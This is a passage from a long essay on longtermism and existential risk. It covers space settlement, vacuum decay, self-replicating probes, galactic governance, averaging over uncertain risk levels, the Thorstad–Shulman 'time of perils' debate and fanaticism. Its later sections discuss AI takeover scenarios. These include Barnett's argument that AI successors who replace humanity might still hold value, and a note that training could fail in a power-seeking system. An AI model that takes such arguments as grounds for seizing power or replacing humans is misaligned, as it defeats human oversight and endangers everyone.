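In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) replies that distance would protect settlements from human-made dangers too. Wars between planets would be slow and difficult, and settlements that had few dealings with one another would have few reasons to fight. A hostile AI system or a harmful ideology could still travel by radio, but it would only reach settlements that were listening. Some groups would settle remote planets to get away from everyone else, and might cut off contact. If 1 percent of a thousand settlements did this, ten of them might survive a danger that spread through communication and ruined the other 990, and a few survivors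 would be enough for civilisation to have a long future.

Readers of Rendall's post raised good objections. A hostile AI could send a probe to a silent settlement, which is much easier than sending colonists. Isolation within the Solar System offers little protection, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Early settlements would also depend on advanced technology and perhaps on supplies from Earth, so the settlers might die out soon after the people on Earth did.

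Defenders are in a better position in a war between stars. Another reader cites an estimate that a laser is effective against a target that can dodge only if the target is within about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon. The nearest star is more than four light-years away. An attacker would need an enormous lens to hit anything at that distance, and the defenders might see it being built. Rendall notes that, among scholars who find it useful to compare attack with defence in wars on Earth, most think defence usually has the advantage.

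Thorstad's objection is strongest against settlements within the Solar System and against people who expect space travel to bring safety soon. It is weaker for the period after advanced AI, because he sets aside the effects of AI. If an AI system able to hunt people across many planets were aligned, it could also defend them. Wars and pathogens would then make up more of the remaining risk, and distance helps against both. A voyage between stars might take decades, so an infected crew would probably fall ill long before arriving.

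### Dangers that spread

Settling other planets doesn't protect against a single event that can destroy every settlement. In *The Precipice*, Ord described war, disease, tyranny and bad values as somewhat correlated across planets, meaning that trouble on one makes trouble on the others more likely. He considered the correlation almost complete for unaligned AI and vacuum collapse.

A galactic-scale risk is one that could destroy a civilisation spread over many star systems. If each of N settlements has an independent chance g per century of causing such a disaster, the total risk per century is 1 − (1 − g)^N. With 1,000 settlements and g equal to 1 in 100,000, the total is about 1 percent. Adding settlements raises this risk, although it lowers the risk from local disasters.

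In a simple example that combines the two effects, Ord gives each planet a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a 1 in 1 million chance of destroying every planet.

| Settled planets | Risk of losing all to separate local disasters | Risk that one planet destroys them all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
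| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

The safest number of planets in this example is six. That number depends on invented inputs, but the pattern is more general. A few settlements provide most of the protection against local disasters, and each additional one adds to the risk of a disaster that spreads.

Ord points out that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep the total at 1 percent per century, each system's chance of causing a galactic disaster could be no higher than 1 in 10 trillion, since the galaxy may be only as safe as its most reckless system. He doesn't think a larger population within one system has the same effect, because a well-governed system can restrain its most reckless citizens.

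Expansion is not necessarily a mistake if it raises the risk, because a larger civilisation also produces more value while it lasts. Suppose that spreading disasters are the only danger, that g is 1 in 100,000, and that every settlement produces the same value per century. A single settlement would last 100,000 centuries on average. A thousand settlements would last about 100 centuries but produce a thousand times as much in each, so the expected total is almost the same. This holds however quickly the number of settlements grows. Tarsney's settlement model gives much larger returns to expansion partly because it holds the yearly risk constant as people spread.

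Expansion is still worthwhile if a single settlement would end for other reasons before a galactic disaster. With one settlement and a g of 1 in 10 trillion per century, the average time to a galactic disaster would be 10^15 years, and the settlement's star would have died long before then. Settling other systems would then add a great deal of value for very little risk. The case for expansion therefore depends heavily on whether g is 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10 trillion or zero, which is partly a question for physicists.

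### Vacuum decay

Physicists use the word "vacuum" for the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill space. The present vacuum may be only a local low point, like a hollow on a hillside above a deeper valley. Such a "metastable" state can last for a very long time, but a large enough disturbance would cause vacuum decay, a change to the lower-energy state.

*Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics, compares vacuum decay to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. Making a bubble's surface takes energy, while filling its inside with the more stable state releases energy. A very small bubble has a lot of surface for its size, so it shrinks and disappears. Above a critical size, filling the bubble releases more energy than making its surface takes, and the bubble grows. A bubble of the new vacuum would expand at nearly the speed of light, so it would arrive with almost no warning. The laws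 of physics inside it would be different, and chemistry as we know it would be impossible.

The Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, gives some reason to think that the vacuum is metastable. If physicists extend the theory to energies far above those they have tested, the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark imply that a lower-energy state probably exists. But the theory may not hold at those energies. Even if it does, spontaneous decay is extraordinarily unlikely while stars still shine, so the concern here is that someone might cause it.

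Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about both questions and received 20 replies. The average probability given for the vacuum being metastable was 45.6 percent, but few respondents had physical reasons for an answer near that figure. Seven answered between 70 and 95 percent, mostly because they trusted the Standard Model's prediction. Seven answered 10 percent or less, many because they expected new physics to make the vacuum stable. The other six answered 50 percent, often to say that nobody knows.

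People who discuss the dangers of space settlement sometimes use a figure of about 50 percent for vacuum decay. That figure is the estimated chance that decay is possible in principle, not the chance that a civilisation could cause it, let alone that one will.

Stone and colleagues asked separately how likely it is that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably cause decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 physicists answered zero, while five answered between 90 and 100 percent. The paper gives an average of 18.8 percent, but if the individual answers it describes are correct, the average must be at least 25.5 percent, because they include five answers of at least 90 percent, one of 50 and one of 10. An average is also a poor summary of two such opposed groups. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared that the media would use the results to attack present-day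 experiments, and the survey team suspects that the same fear lowered some of the answers.

Four of the physicists who answered zero argued that if anything could cause decay, it would already have happened, in the hot early universe or during the billions of years since. Those who gave high answers reasoned that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. But those laws allow a black hole heavier than all the matter in the observable universe, and no civilisation could collect enough material to make one.

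Cosmic rays are also evidence that ordinary particle colliders won't trigger vacuum decay. According to *Destroying the universe*, if the most energetic cosmic ray ever detected hit a stationary proton, the collision would be about 50 times as energetic as those at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator in use, so the next few generations of colliders should be safe. Stone and colleagues also stress that their survey has no bearing on the safety of present or planned experiments.

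Cosmic rays are weaker evidence about what a much more advanced civilisation might do on purpose. According to the essay, a bubble large enough to grow would need less than a kilojoule, about a quarter of a food calorie. But that energy would have to be arranged as a precise spherical shell of very many Higgs bosons moving inwards together, a pattern that random collisions hardly ever produce. Even making single Higgs bosons with enough energy might take an accelerator 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon, and the debris it produced would probably spoil the pattern.

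Tiny black holes might offer another route, though physicists disagree about whether they would help. With existing methods, a civilisation would need an accelerator nearly as long as the Milky Way's radius to make one by colliding two particles.

*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately cause vacuum decay at about 25 percent. This combines a 10 percent chance that the Higgs field makes it possible with a 16 percent chance that some unknown feature of quantum gravity does. The 16 percent figure is close to a guess, and the essay more or less says so. It also rates doing so with only the Solar System's resources as very unlikely. If causing decay takes the resources of a whole galaxy, N in the formula should count only the groups that control that much, and there may be very few of these even among billions of settlements.

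### Strange matter and self-replicating probes

The protons and neutrons in ordinary matter consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, the strange quark. Some physicists have suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter, and that a small droplet of it, a strangelet, might convert any ordinary matter it touched. This is the matter some people feared the American collider would create.

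Nobody has observed a strangelet, and even if they exist, they might not spread. A positively charged strangelet would repel atomic nuclei instead of absorbing them. To endanger a galaxy, strangelets would also have to travel from one star to the next. Collisions between neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of dead stars, might already scatter them. But astronomers see ordinary stars everywhere, which suggests that these collisions do not start a runaway conversion. We have no evidence this good about vacuum decay, because nobody could see a bubble of new vacuum before it arrived.

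Self-replicating probes need no new physics. Each would fly to another star, mine its planets or asteroids, build copies of itself and send them on. After 37 doublings, one probe would become more than 100 billion, comparable to the number of stars in the Milky Way. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes could cross the galaxy in about a million years, plus building time. Someone might design them to destroy every civilisation they found, or a copying error might make harmless probes dangerous.

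Probes, unlike a vacuum bubble, can be stopped. Settlers with the resources of a whole star system could watch for arriving probes and destroy them while they were few. A commenter on Rendall's post notes that copying gives hostile machines no particular advantage over friendly machines that can do the same. The greater danger may be in empty systems, where probes could multiply for thousands of years before attacking, so defenders would need to send their own machines there first.

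| Danger | Is it physically possible? | How fast could it spread? | Could settlements defend themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | Unknown | Almost at the speed of light | No known defence |
| Strange matter | Unknown | Slower than light, if it could spread between stars at all | Perhaps |
| Self-replicating probes | Almost certainly | Slower than light | Probably, if they prepared early |

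### Would a settled galaxy destroy itself?

Some people conclude that interstellar travel would probably doom the long-term future. The reasoning, as given in one comment on Rendall's post, is that at the limits of technology some weapons will defeat every defence, and a single settlement could build one, on purpose or by accident. Distant settlements would be very hard to govern, since messages could take thousands of years to arrive. The more settlements there are, the more likely it is that one of them will end everything, and over a long enough time this becomes nearly certain.

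The last step is correct only if g stays above zero. The risks in different systems are partly correlated because the same laws of physics apply everywhere. If those laws rule out artificial vacuum decay, no number of attempts will cause it. On the essay's estimate, there is a 75 percent chance that nobody can cause it deliberately, so the chance that deliberate vacuum decay ever ends civilisation is at most 25 percent, however many systems people settle. Other dangers, including some that nobody has thought of yet, would add to that risk.

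The claim about weapons is also doubtful for any weapon that travels slower than light, since distance gives defenders time to respond. Vacuum decay is the best example of a danger with no defence, but physicists do not know whether it is possible.

Critics of the argument add that a civilisation able to settle the galaxy would foresee the danger. People would probably develop advanced AI long before settling many stars, and aligned AI could work out which experiments were dangerous and travel with the settlers to prevent them. This reply is plausible, but it assumes that everyone who knows about a danger will avoid it. Someone might want to cause vacuum decay, for instance to end vast suffering that they saw no other way to stop.

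The expansion of the universe offers some protection, because it carries distant galaxies apart so fast that light leaving one now will never reach others. *Destroying the universe* models settlers who spread from our galaxy at the speed of light, with some chance that each galaxy they reach triggers vacuum decay. The model's equations imply that if the reachable universe would contain 100 such triggers on average, about 12 percent of the settled galaxies would survive. With 1,000 triggers, about 1.2 percent would. Most of the survivors are near the frontier, where the decay never reaches them.

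If a newly settled galaxy took a million years to trigger vacuum decay, the frontier could stay ahead of the decay only by moving at more than 99.99 percent of the speed of light, and slower settlers might lose everything. The expansion of the universe gives no protection within the Milky Way, because gravity holds the galaxy's stars together.

If civilisations exist elsewhere, they could also cause a galactic disaster, whether or not humanity ever leaves the Earth. For example, a vacuum bubble might already be on its way. This risk would be part of n, but nothing people did on Earth could lower it. It would also make staying on Earth less valuable, since doing so would remove only the risk from human settlements.

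### Governance before settlement

Christopher Lankhof, in *Security Among The Stars*, argues that space settlement could make civilisation considerably safer at a manageable cost if done well, and that people should shape it while it is still at an early stage. *Destroying the universe*, however, concludes that if a civilisation can cause vacuum decay, letting everyone settle space without any rules would be unwise. These positions are compatible, because a few well-governed settlements could provide nearly all the protection of dispersal while people waited to learn more physics before expanding further.

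A galactic disaster becomes likely when many groups have the power to cause one and pursue different aims. A civilisation could therefore lower the risk by limiting how many such groups exist, how much power they have or how far their aims differ.

Ord suggests several ways to settle many systems without creating many dangerous groups. Some systems could contain only machines that collected energy or did other useful work. In others, people could live with fairly simple technology, or in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. He has also long thought that settlements should share a constitution that bans hostile acts and the preparation of advanced weapons. This would help to prevent wars, but it would do less to prevent accidents, which could happen even if everyone wanted peace.

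Another proposal is to limit the resources that any one group may own. If causing vacuum decay takes the energy of a thousand stars, a limit of one star per group would prevent it, unless groups pooled their energy in secret. Somebody would have to enforce the limit, and an enforcer stronger than everyone else might have enough power to destroy the galaxy. If the settlements enforced the limit together, they would all have to keep cooperating for as long as civilisation lasted.

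AI monitors like those Forethought proposes for weapons on Earth could watch each star system for a short list of forbidden projects. They would need the power to stop a project themselves, because a warning would take years to reach even the nearest star, and a warning that someone had triggered vacuum decay would arrive barely ahead of the bubble.

To prevent galactic disasters, a system of control would have to reach almost everywhere people settle. Suppose people settle 100 billion star systems and only one in a million escapes control, leaving 100,000 uncontrolled. If each of these independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance per century of causing a galactic disaster, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent per century.

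Common rules would be easiest to set up before the first settlers left, because afterwards groups might develop different values or refuse to join. But early ships would probably be slow, so the first departure may not be the last chance. Faster ships could overtake them decades later and bring the rules, if the settlers were willing to accept them.

Rules that had to hold across a galaxy for millions of years would amount to the lock-in that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, with a copy of the governing institution in every star system. The designers could let the institution accept corrections from Earth, but a correction would take tens of thousands of years to reach the far side of the Milky Way, and anyone who learned to forge one could disable the safeguards. If they allowed no corrections, any mistake in the original rules would spread to every settled system. Rules that banned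 only the few acts that could destroy everyone would leave less room for such mistakes, but they would miss any danger the designers had not foreseen.

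## What follows from not knowing how low risk will fall?

Nobody knows what the risk per century will be after advanced AI arrives. Putting the average of several guesses into the formula v/r can make the future look hundreds of times less valuable than it is.

### Averaging over levels of risk

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that residual risk settles at 1 percent per century and a 10 percent chance that it settles at one in a million. The future is worth 99 centuries in the first case and almost a million in the second, so its expected value is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 999,999, or about 100,000 centuries. Calculating the value from the average risk, about 0.9 percent, would give only about 110 centuries.

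The shortcut fails because it applies the same average risk in every century. A civilisation facing a 1 percent risk per century would probably die out early, so one still alive after 1,000 centuries would almost certainly be in the safer world.

| Centuries survived | Chance of surviving that long | Chance if the average risk applied forever | Risk in the next century, for a survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
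| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 43% | 40% | 0.77% |
| 500 | 10.6% | 1.1% | 0.056% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.0005% |

Economists know this pattern from discount rates, the percentages by which they reduce the weight of future costs and benefits each year. Martin Weitzman showed that when the right rate is uncertain, the average rate over long periods approaches the lowest plausible one. Christian Gollier got the opposite result by comparing projects by their value at a future date instead of today. A survey of the resulting debate, quoted in a comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*, reports wide agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct. This disagreement doesn't arise for extinction, because the chance of surviving a given number of centuries is the average of the chances under each possible level of risk.

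*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies the point to two published estimates. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent per year, while the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally likely, humanity's expected survival time is about 5,500 years. Calculating from the average of the two rates would give only about 1,800 years.

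The expected length of the future also depends on whether a small risk certainly exists or only might exist. Another comment on *The discount rate is not zero* raises the possibility that our universe is a computer simulation that its makers could switch off. If there is a 10 percent chance that this danger is real and amounts to 0.1 percent per century, and civilisation would otherwise last 10 million centuries, the expected length of the future is about 9 million centuries. A danger that certainly existed and amounted to 0.01 percent per century would have the same average risk per century, but would reduce the expected length to 10,000 centuries.

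### Where the expected value lies

In the example with risks of 1 percent and one in a million, the safer world has a 10 percent chance of occurring but accounts for 99.9 percent of the expected value. The next table shows how much three changes would add to the total expected value, first with no limit on how long civilisation can last and then with a limit of a million years.

| Change | Gain with no limit | Gain with a million-year limit |
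|---|---|---|
| Halve the risk in the dangerous world, to 0.5% | 0.09% | 8% |
| Raise the chance of the safe world from 10% to 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Halve the risk in the safe world, to one in 2 million | 100% | 0.2% |

If there is no limit on how long the future can last, raising the probability of the safe world by one percentage point is worth over a hundred times as much as halving the risk in the dangerous one. Halving the risk in the safe world would be worth even more, but that risk is already one in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone today could halve it. If the future can last at most a million years, halving the risk in the dangerous world is worth nearly as much as the extra percentage point. The case for concentrating on very safe worlds therefore depends on the future being able to last much longer than a million years, or on later centuries being worth much more than early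 ones.

This uncertainty weakens one version of the argument about stubborn risks, in which wars and pathogens keep existential risk at perhaps 0.1 or 1 percent per century after AI arrives, and work to reduce it gradually lowers it. That work may do a great deal of good in such a world, but if much safer worlds are reasonably likely, they contain most of the expected value.

In a second, stronger version, lasting solutions matter far more than partial reductions. Total risk is a sum, so a single source that stays at 0.1 percent per century keeps the total at least that high, however low the others fall, and can prevent the world from becoming very safe. Suppose there are three such risks, and people have an independent 50 percent chance of solving each one permanently. The chance of solving all three is 12.5 percent. Raising the chance for one of them to 60 percent raises the overall chance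 to 15 percent, which makes the future about a fifth more valuable.

But it does not single out non-AI risks. The recurring risk from AI, a, also has to become tiny, and if that is the hardest condition to meet, AI safety work offers the largest gains.

Uncertainty also makes it harder to estimate the value of getting safely through the arrival of AI. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In a well-governed world, the arrival of AI carries a 2 percent risk and the future afterwards is worth a million centuries. In a badly governed one, it carries a 50 percent risk and the future is worth 100 centuries. Multiplying the average risk of 26 percent by the average future of about 500,000 centuries suggests that a perfectly safe arrival would add 130,000 centuries. The true gain is still large, but at about 10,000 centuries it is thirteen times smaller, because most of the danger is in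 the world with little future to save.

### The time of perils dispute

The importance of very safe worlds depends on how likely they are. Carl Shulman wrote that the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives (Shulman 2022, *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, quoted in Rethink Priorities' report on the time of perils). He was answering the claim that long-run risk will stay well above zero because old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology becomes easier to obtain. *The discount rate is not zero* estimated that humanity could expect to last another 8,200 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 1.2 percent per century.

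Some of Shulman's reasons are familiar, such as protection from natural disasters, settlements in space, and aligned AI that stops misaligned AI. He also gives several others:

- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation could make civilisation immune to biological threats.
- Advanced technology could protect neutral countries from the effects of a nuclear winter.
- Local production with short supply chains would let industry regrow after a disruption.
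- AI police could enforce treaties against wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Shulman expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable condition. That condition could be lasting safety, but it could also be a lasting tyranny. If each century brought a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 5 percent chance of reaching lasting safety, civilisation would have about a five in six chance of becoming safe before a catastrophe happened.

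He puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe condition above 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, he notes, the expected length of the future is nearly as great, in orders of magnitude, as if safety were certain. Rejecting his conclusion would require well over 99 percent confidence that civilisation will never become that safe. One reader objected that misaligned AI alone might cause a risk of 1 to 5 percent per century. A reply put the figure nearer one in a million, because vast numbers of aligned systems would already control the available resources.

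Thorstad is much more doubtful. In *High risk, low reward*, he observes that people who think existential risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning might suggest that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain how people will learn to control what they invent.

Thorstad finds in Sagan and Ord the explanation that risk will fall because humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that civilisation will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain more than 5 percent of the world's population, so a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as one of those countries, and at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. He thinks the hypothesis that risk will fall needs a far larger change. But his calculation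 covers only how much a united world would care about survival. Unity could also prevent great-power war directly, by removing the rival powers.

Another explanation comes from a model of economic growth by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which existential risk is proportional to

C^ε / H^β,

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of goods and services that improve safety, and ε and β measure how strongly each affects risk. As people become richer, further consumption adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose by dying. A rational society therefore moves workers from consumption to safety. Risk may rise at first, but under certain conditions it then falls quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

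Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has three objections. First, he argues that the main dangers come from technology rather than consumption, in which case the model's results may not hold. Second, safety research can create dangers of its own. Third, real societies do not divide their resources in the best way, because each country suffers only part of the harm from a global catastrophe and would rather let others pay to prevent it. This last objection would still apply after AI arrived, because countries could still spend too little on safety even if AI made it cheap.

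Thorstad does not address whether AI will end the time of perils, because he considers the question too difficult for one paper. His doubts therefore have little bearing on Shulman's main route to safety. But they do suggest that if AI failed to reduce risk, civilisation could not count on wisdom or wealth to do so.

### Replies to Thorstad

*Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that assuming a constant extinction rate exaggerates some dangers. For example, superintelligent AI is either possible or not, so civilisation does not face that uncertainty afresh every century. The essay's estimate of a 5 or 10 percent chance of secure long-term survival is harder to defend. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5 or 50 percent, the reply was that it was a subjective judgement, though 0.5 percent seemed too low.

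In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to Thorstad's paper on moral mathematics, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that preventing a catastrophe can be very valuable even if lasting safety is unlikely. If there is only a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 percent chance that a civilisation saved from one catastrophe would avoid all the others on the way there, preventing that catastrophe is a hundredth as valuable as it would be if safety were certain to follow. But if a safe future would be worth many billions of times as much as the present century, a factor of a hundred hardly matters. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the EA Forum, his calculations broadly assume that we are not in a time of perils. That assumption excludes the futures in which risk falls to near zero, which would contribute most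 of the expected value.

Thorstad's time-of-perils model shows how much the possibility of very low later risk matters. If risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, from 20 to 18 percent, is worth 1.6 centuries when later risk is 1 percent per century, 16 when it is 0.1 percent, and 160 when it is 0.01 percent. Someone who considers the three equally likely should value the cut at about 59 centuries, the average of those values. Using the average later risk of 0.37 percent instead gives only about 4 centuries.

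Thorstad's other argument is that the population may shrink. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether leading longtermists had answered him. Ryan Greenblatt replied that natural selection will probably raise fertility again eventually, since people who want large families leave more descendants. He added that some people already hope to create vast numbers of digital minds, and he cited Shulman's comment as the answer to Thorstad's argument about risk.

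These replies establish less than Shulman believes but enough to matter. In the example with risks of 1 percent and one in a million, the safer world holds most of the expected value if its probability is above roughly 1 in 10,000. Thorstad gives good reasons not to assume that risk will fall, but they don't come close to showing that the probability is lower than that. The replies also add a premise to the case for reducing existential risk, as the commenter mhendric points out under the post by Bentham's Bulldog. The case now requires that some technology can nearly eliminate the danger from all the others, and people who doubt that AI will become so powerful may find it much less attractive.

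### Multiplying the premises

A Rethink Priorities report illustrates how improbable the strong version of the time of perils might be. If all 18 of its premises are necessary and independent, and each has a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.5^18, or 0.00038 percent. At 75 percent each, it is 0.56 percent. The report's figure for 25 percent each is a hundred times too high, and the correct value is about 0.0000000015 percent.

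The report warns that these numbers "should mean little to you", because some premises may be unnecessary and their truth is probably correlated. It also mentions the "multiple stage fallacy", a term associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* lists three mistakes that he thinks people make when they multiply many probabilities:

- They do not raise their estimate for a later step enough after assuming that the earlier ones have happened.
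- They overlook other ways of reaching the same result.
- They give every step a middling probability, so a long enough list makes any conclusion look nearly impossible.

Correlation between the premises can, by itself, greatly change the chance that all of them are true. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is well governed, and that each premise has a 95 percent chance of being true if it is and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. Each premise still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all 18 are true is about 20 percent, some 50,000 times higher than if they were independent.

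Most of the 18 premises are also irrelevant to how low risk will fall. Several concern the danger from AI today, and others concern animals, digital minds or moral theory. Only five are about whether aligned AI would make the world lastingly safe. If those five are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 3 percent. That is enough for very safe worlds to hold more than 99 percent of the expected value in the example. If the chance were instead 0.00038 percent, the result for all 18 premises, those worlds would add only about 4 centuries to a future worth about 100 centuries, and the version of the argument about gradually reducing a moderate risk would be the better one.

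### Tiny probabilities of vast value

If the value at stake is large enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 0.01 percent chance to an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 happy people, which makes the expected number 10^48. Lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10^20 would then create 10^28 lives in expectation, more than a billion billion times the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, an action that will almost certainly achieve nothing could be better than curing a major disease.

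Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous value determine what to do. Bentham's Bulldog accepts fanaticism for the purposes of the argument, and adds that there is some chance of creating infinite value. The commenter Arepo objects that if any chance of infinite value makes an action infinitely good in expectation, then every action is infinitely good, because some such chance always remains. Expected value then couldn't be used to compare actions. *High risk, low reward* adds that people may be unable to create infinite value, since they can reach only a finite region of space.

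Some critics argue that larger promised rewards are normally less likely to be obtained, so the low probability may cancel out the vast value. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the probability would have to fall at least as fast as the value rises, and that even slight doubt about whether it does prevents the cancellation. This answer assumes that expected value should guide choices however small the probabilities become, which the critics dispute.

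Someone can reject fanaticism and still accept that very safe worlds are important. A person who ignored every chance below 1 in 1,000 would still count the 10 percent chance in the example and Shulman's 50 percent. The fanaticism objection is much more serious if the chance is close to 0.00038 percent. Rethink Priorities thinks it reasonable to give the strong version of the time of perils a low probability, and says that people who rely on it alone must at least be comfortable acting on chances below 1 percent. It notes that theories that penalise risk or small probabilities would give those chances much less weight.

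The median length of the future depends much less on unlikely outcomes than the mean does. With a 10 percent chance of the safe world, the median is only about 81 centuries, although the mean is about 100,000. With a 60 percent chance, the median rises to about 182,000 centuries. If Shulman is right that safety is more likely than not, the case for a very long future doesn't rest on small probabilities.

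A separate problem is that any one person's effect is tiny. Tarsney's cautious estimate was that $1 million raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10^−14. A donor who ignored all such chances would do nothing, and if everyone reasoned that way, nobody would pay for work that could make a real difference on a large scale. Voters face the same problem, since their votes together decide an election even though a single vote hardly ever does. This argument supports donating only if the combined effort has a fair chance of success.

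### Does preventing extinction soon make a vast future likelier?

The calculations so far assume that a civilisation saved from extinction has a fair chance of a very long future. Grilo (2024) rejects this assumption in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* He combines a typical estimate of how much a dollar reduces extinction risk with an expected future of 1.4 × 10^52 lives, and gets 3 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar. He thinks this figure is mistaken because it assumes that lowering extinction risk by a given amount raises the chance of a vast future by a similar amount. Most of the probability removed from early extinction might instead go to worlds that are only slightly better, such as ones where humanity dies out a little later.

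He compares this with a pen that disappears from a desk while its owner is away for ten minutes. The pen could in principle have travelled 180 million kilometres at the speed of light, but it is probably still in the house. If an intervention's effect shrank exponentially as the value of the possible futures increased, it would have practically no effect on the chance of a vast future.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that if a new danger has a 1 percent chance of ending the universe immediately and otherwise does nothing, removing it raises the expected value of the future by about 1 percent, however vast that future is. Grilo accepts this but thinks such a danger would be practically impossible to remove. He expects risks to be harder to reduce when they last for less time and threaten more value.

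Cotton-Barratt also mentions childbirth, which takes up about 0.0001 percent of a life. Medical care during those hours can add decades to a baby's life expectancy, because birth is unusually dangerous and most people who survive it live for a long time. Grilo answers that the ratio is far more extreme for humanity, since the people alive today are so few compared with those who might follow. But the ratio alone doesn't show that care is useless in a dangerous period, because the value of that care depends on whether later periods are safer.

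Another reader, Dan Keys, imagines many civilisations at humanity's present stage. Some will have vast futures, including some that narrowly escape extinction first. Other, similar civilisations will die out through bad luck. Saving a random one of these civilisations from extinction would therefore be extremely valuable on average, unless vast futures are vanishingly rare. Grilo thinks vast futures are that rare, and asks for an example of an intervention whose measured effects on well-being have not faded within a few centuries. Cotton-Barratt says that people are bad at measuring effects over such periods, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that lasting effects do not exist.

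Grilo is right that delaying extinction is different from preventing it, but he offers no strong reason to expect an exponential decline. Under the constant-risk model, his conclusion seems to hold if the residual risk per century is already fixed, even if we don't know whether it is 1 percent or one in a million. Removing all of this century's risk would then add only one century to the expected future, because nearly all the catastrophes prevented would be in the dangerous world, where another would probably follow before long. But if the arrival of AI is a one-time danger that doesn't affect which of the two risk levels follows, lowering that danger by one percentage point adds about 1,000 centuries.

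## Do all catastrophes destroy the same amount of value?

In the models so far, every existential catastrophe is a total loss. That is roughly right for an asteroid that kills all complex life. But a misaligned AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and might build a civilisation of its own.

To allow for this, suppose that whatever follows a catastrophe is worth a fraction k of what civilisation could still have expected, so that the catastrophe destroys 1 − k of the value. If k is k_n for non-AI catastrophes and k_a for AI catastrophes, and successors face similar risks in their turn, the value of the future once AI has safely arrived is approximately

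v / (n(1 − k_n) + a(1 − k_a)).

Each risk counts in proportion to its probability times the share of value it destroys. Setting both fractions to zero gives the earlier formula, v/(n + a).

### What an AI takeover leaves behind

The forum writer Matthew Barnett argues in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* that a large enough asteroid would kill everyone and prevent any later civilisation from emerging, whereas an AI takeover would leave the future to other beings, who could settle the galaxy. He likens this to each human generation replacing the one before. He still thinks human extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time, but he disputes that it would destroy nearly all future value, at least for a utilitarian who gives equal weight to everyone's well-being, whatever their species.

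If the lives of the AI systems that replaced us would matter, extinction from a non-AI cause is worse than an AI takeover, and ranking catastrophes by probability alone gives AI too much weight. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* offers two reasons to think their lives would matter. On several physicalist views of consciousness, AI systems should be conscious even if they don't share human preferences. Developers also train them on human writing, so they will probably share many human moral concepts.

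Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could answer him by showing that AI systems would not be conscious, or that they would cause immense suffering. Their civilisation might be worth nothing if they were not conscious, and could be worse than nothing if they caused immense suffering, in which case the takeover would destroy more than 100 percent of the future's value.

Even conscious successors might create very little value. In a comment on Barnett's earlier post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, someone who works on AI safety argues that most value will come from deliberate attempts to create good lives, because ordinary economic activity can't produce nearly as much as a by-product. Two civilisations could both try to create good experiences and still disagree about what makes an experience good. A civilisation that disagreed with the commenter might easily produce a hundredth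 as much value, by the commenter's standards, from the same computing power. The commenter expects thoughtful humans to reach similar views after long reflection, and AI systems to differ from them more.

Barnett replies that happiness counts equally whether someone seeks it selfishly or creates it for others. A large population of AI systems that each consumed little might also contain more well-being than a small, rich human population. When an argument judges successors by human values, he suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" and asking whether it still sounds impartial.

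He recommends suspending judgement, because AI successors could turn out much better than humans or much worse. But this uncertainty doesn't give human and AI futures the same expected value. If AI successors are equally likely to create as much value as humans or none, a takeover destroys half the expected value. At the same odds, they would have to create twice as much value as humans in the good case for the expected loss to be zero.

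The evidence from training is also weaker than it looks. Developers will train AI systems not to seize power, so training would have partly failed in any system that did. Such a system might understand human moral concepts well but not care about them.

### Who could replace humanity?

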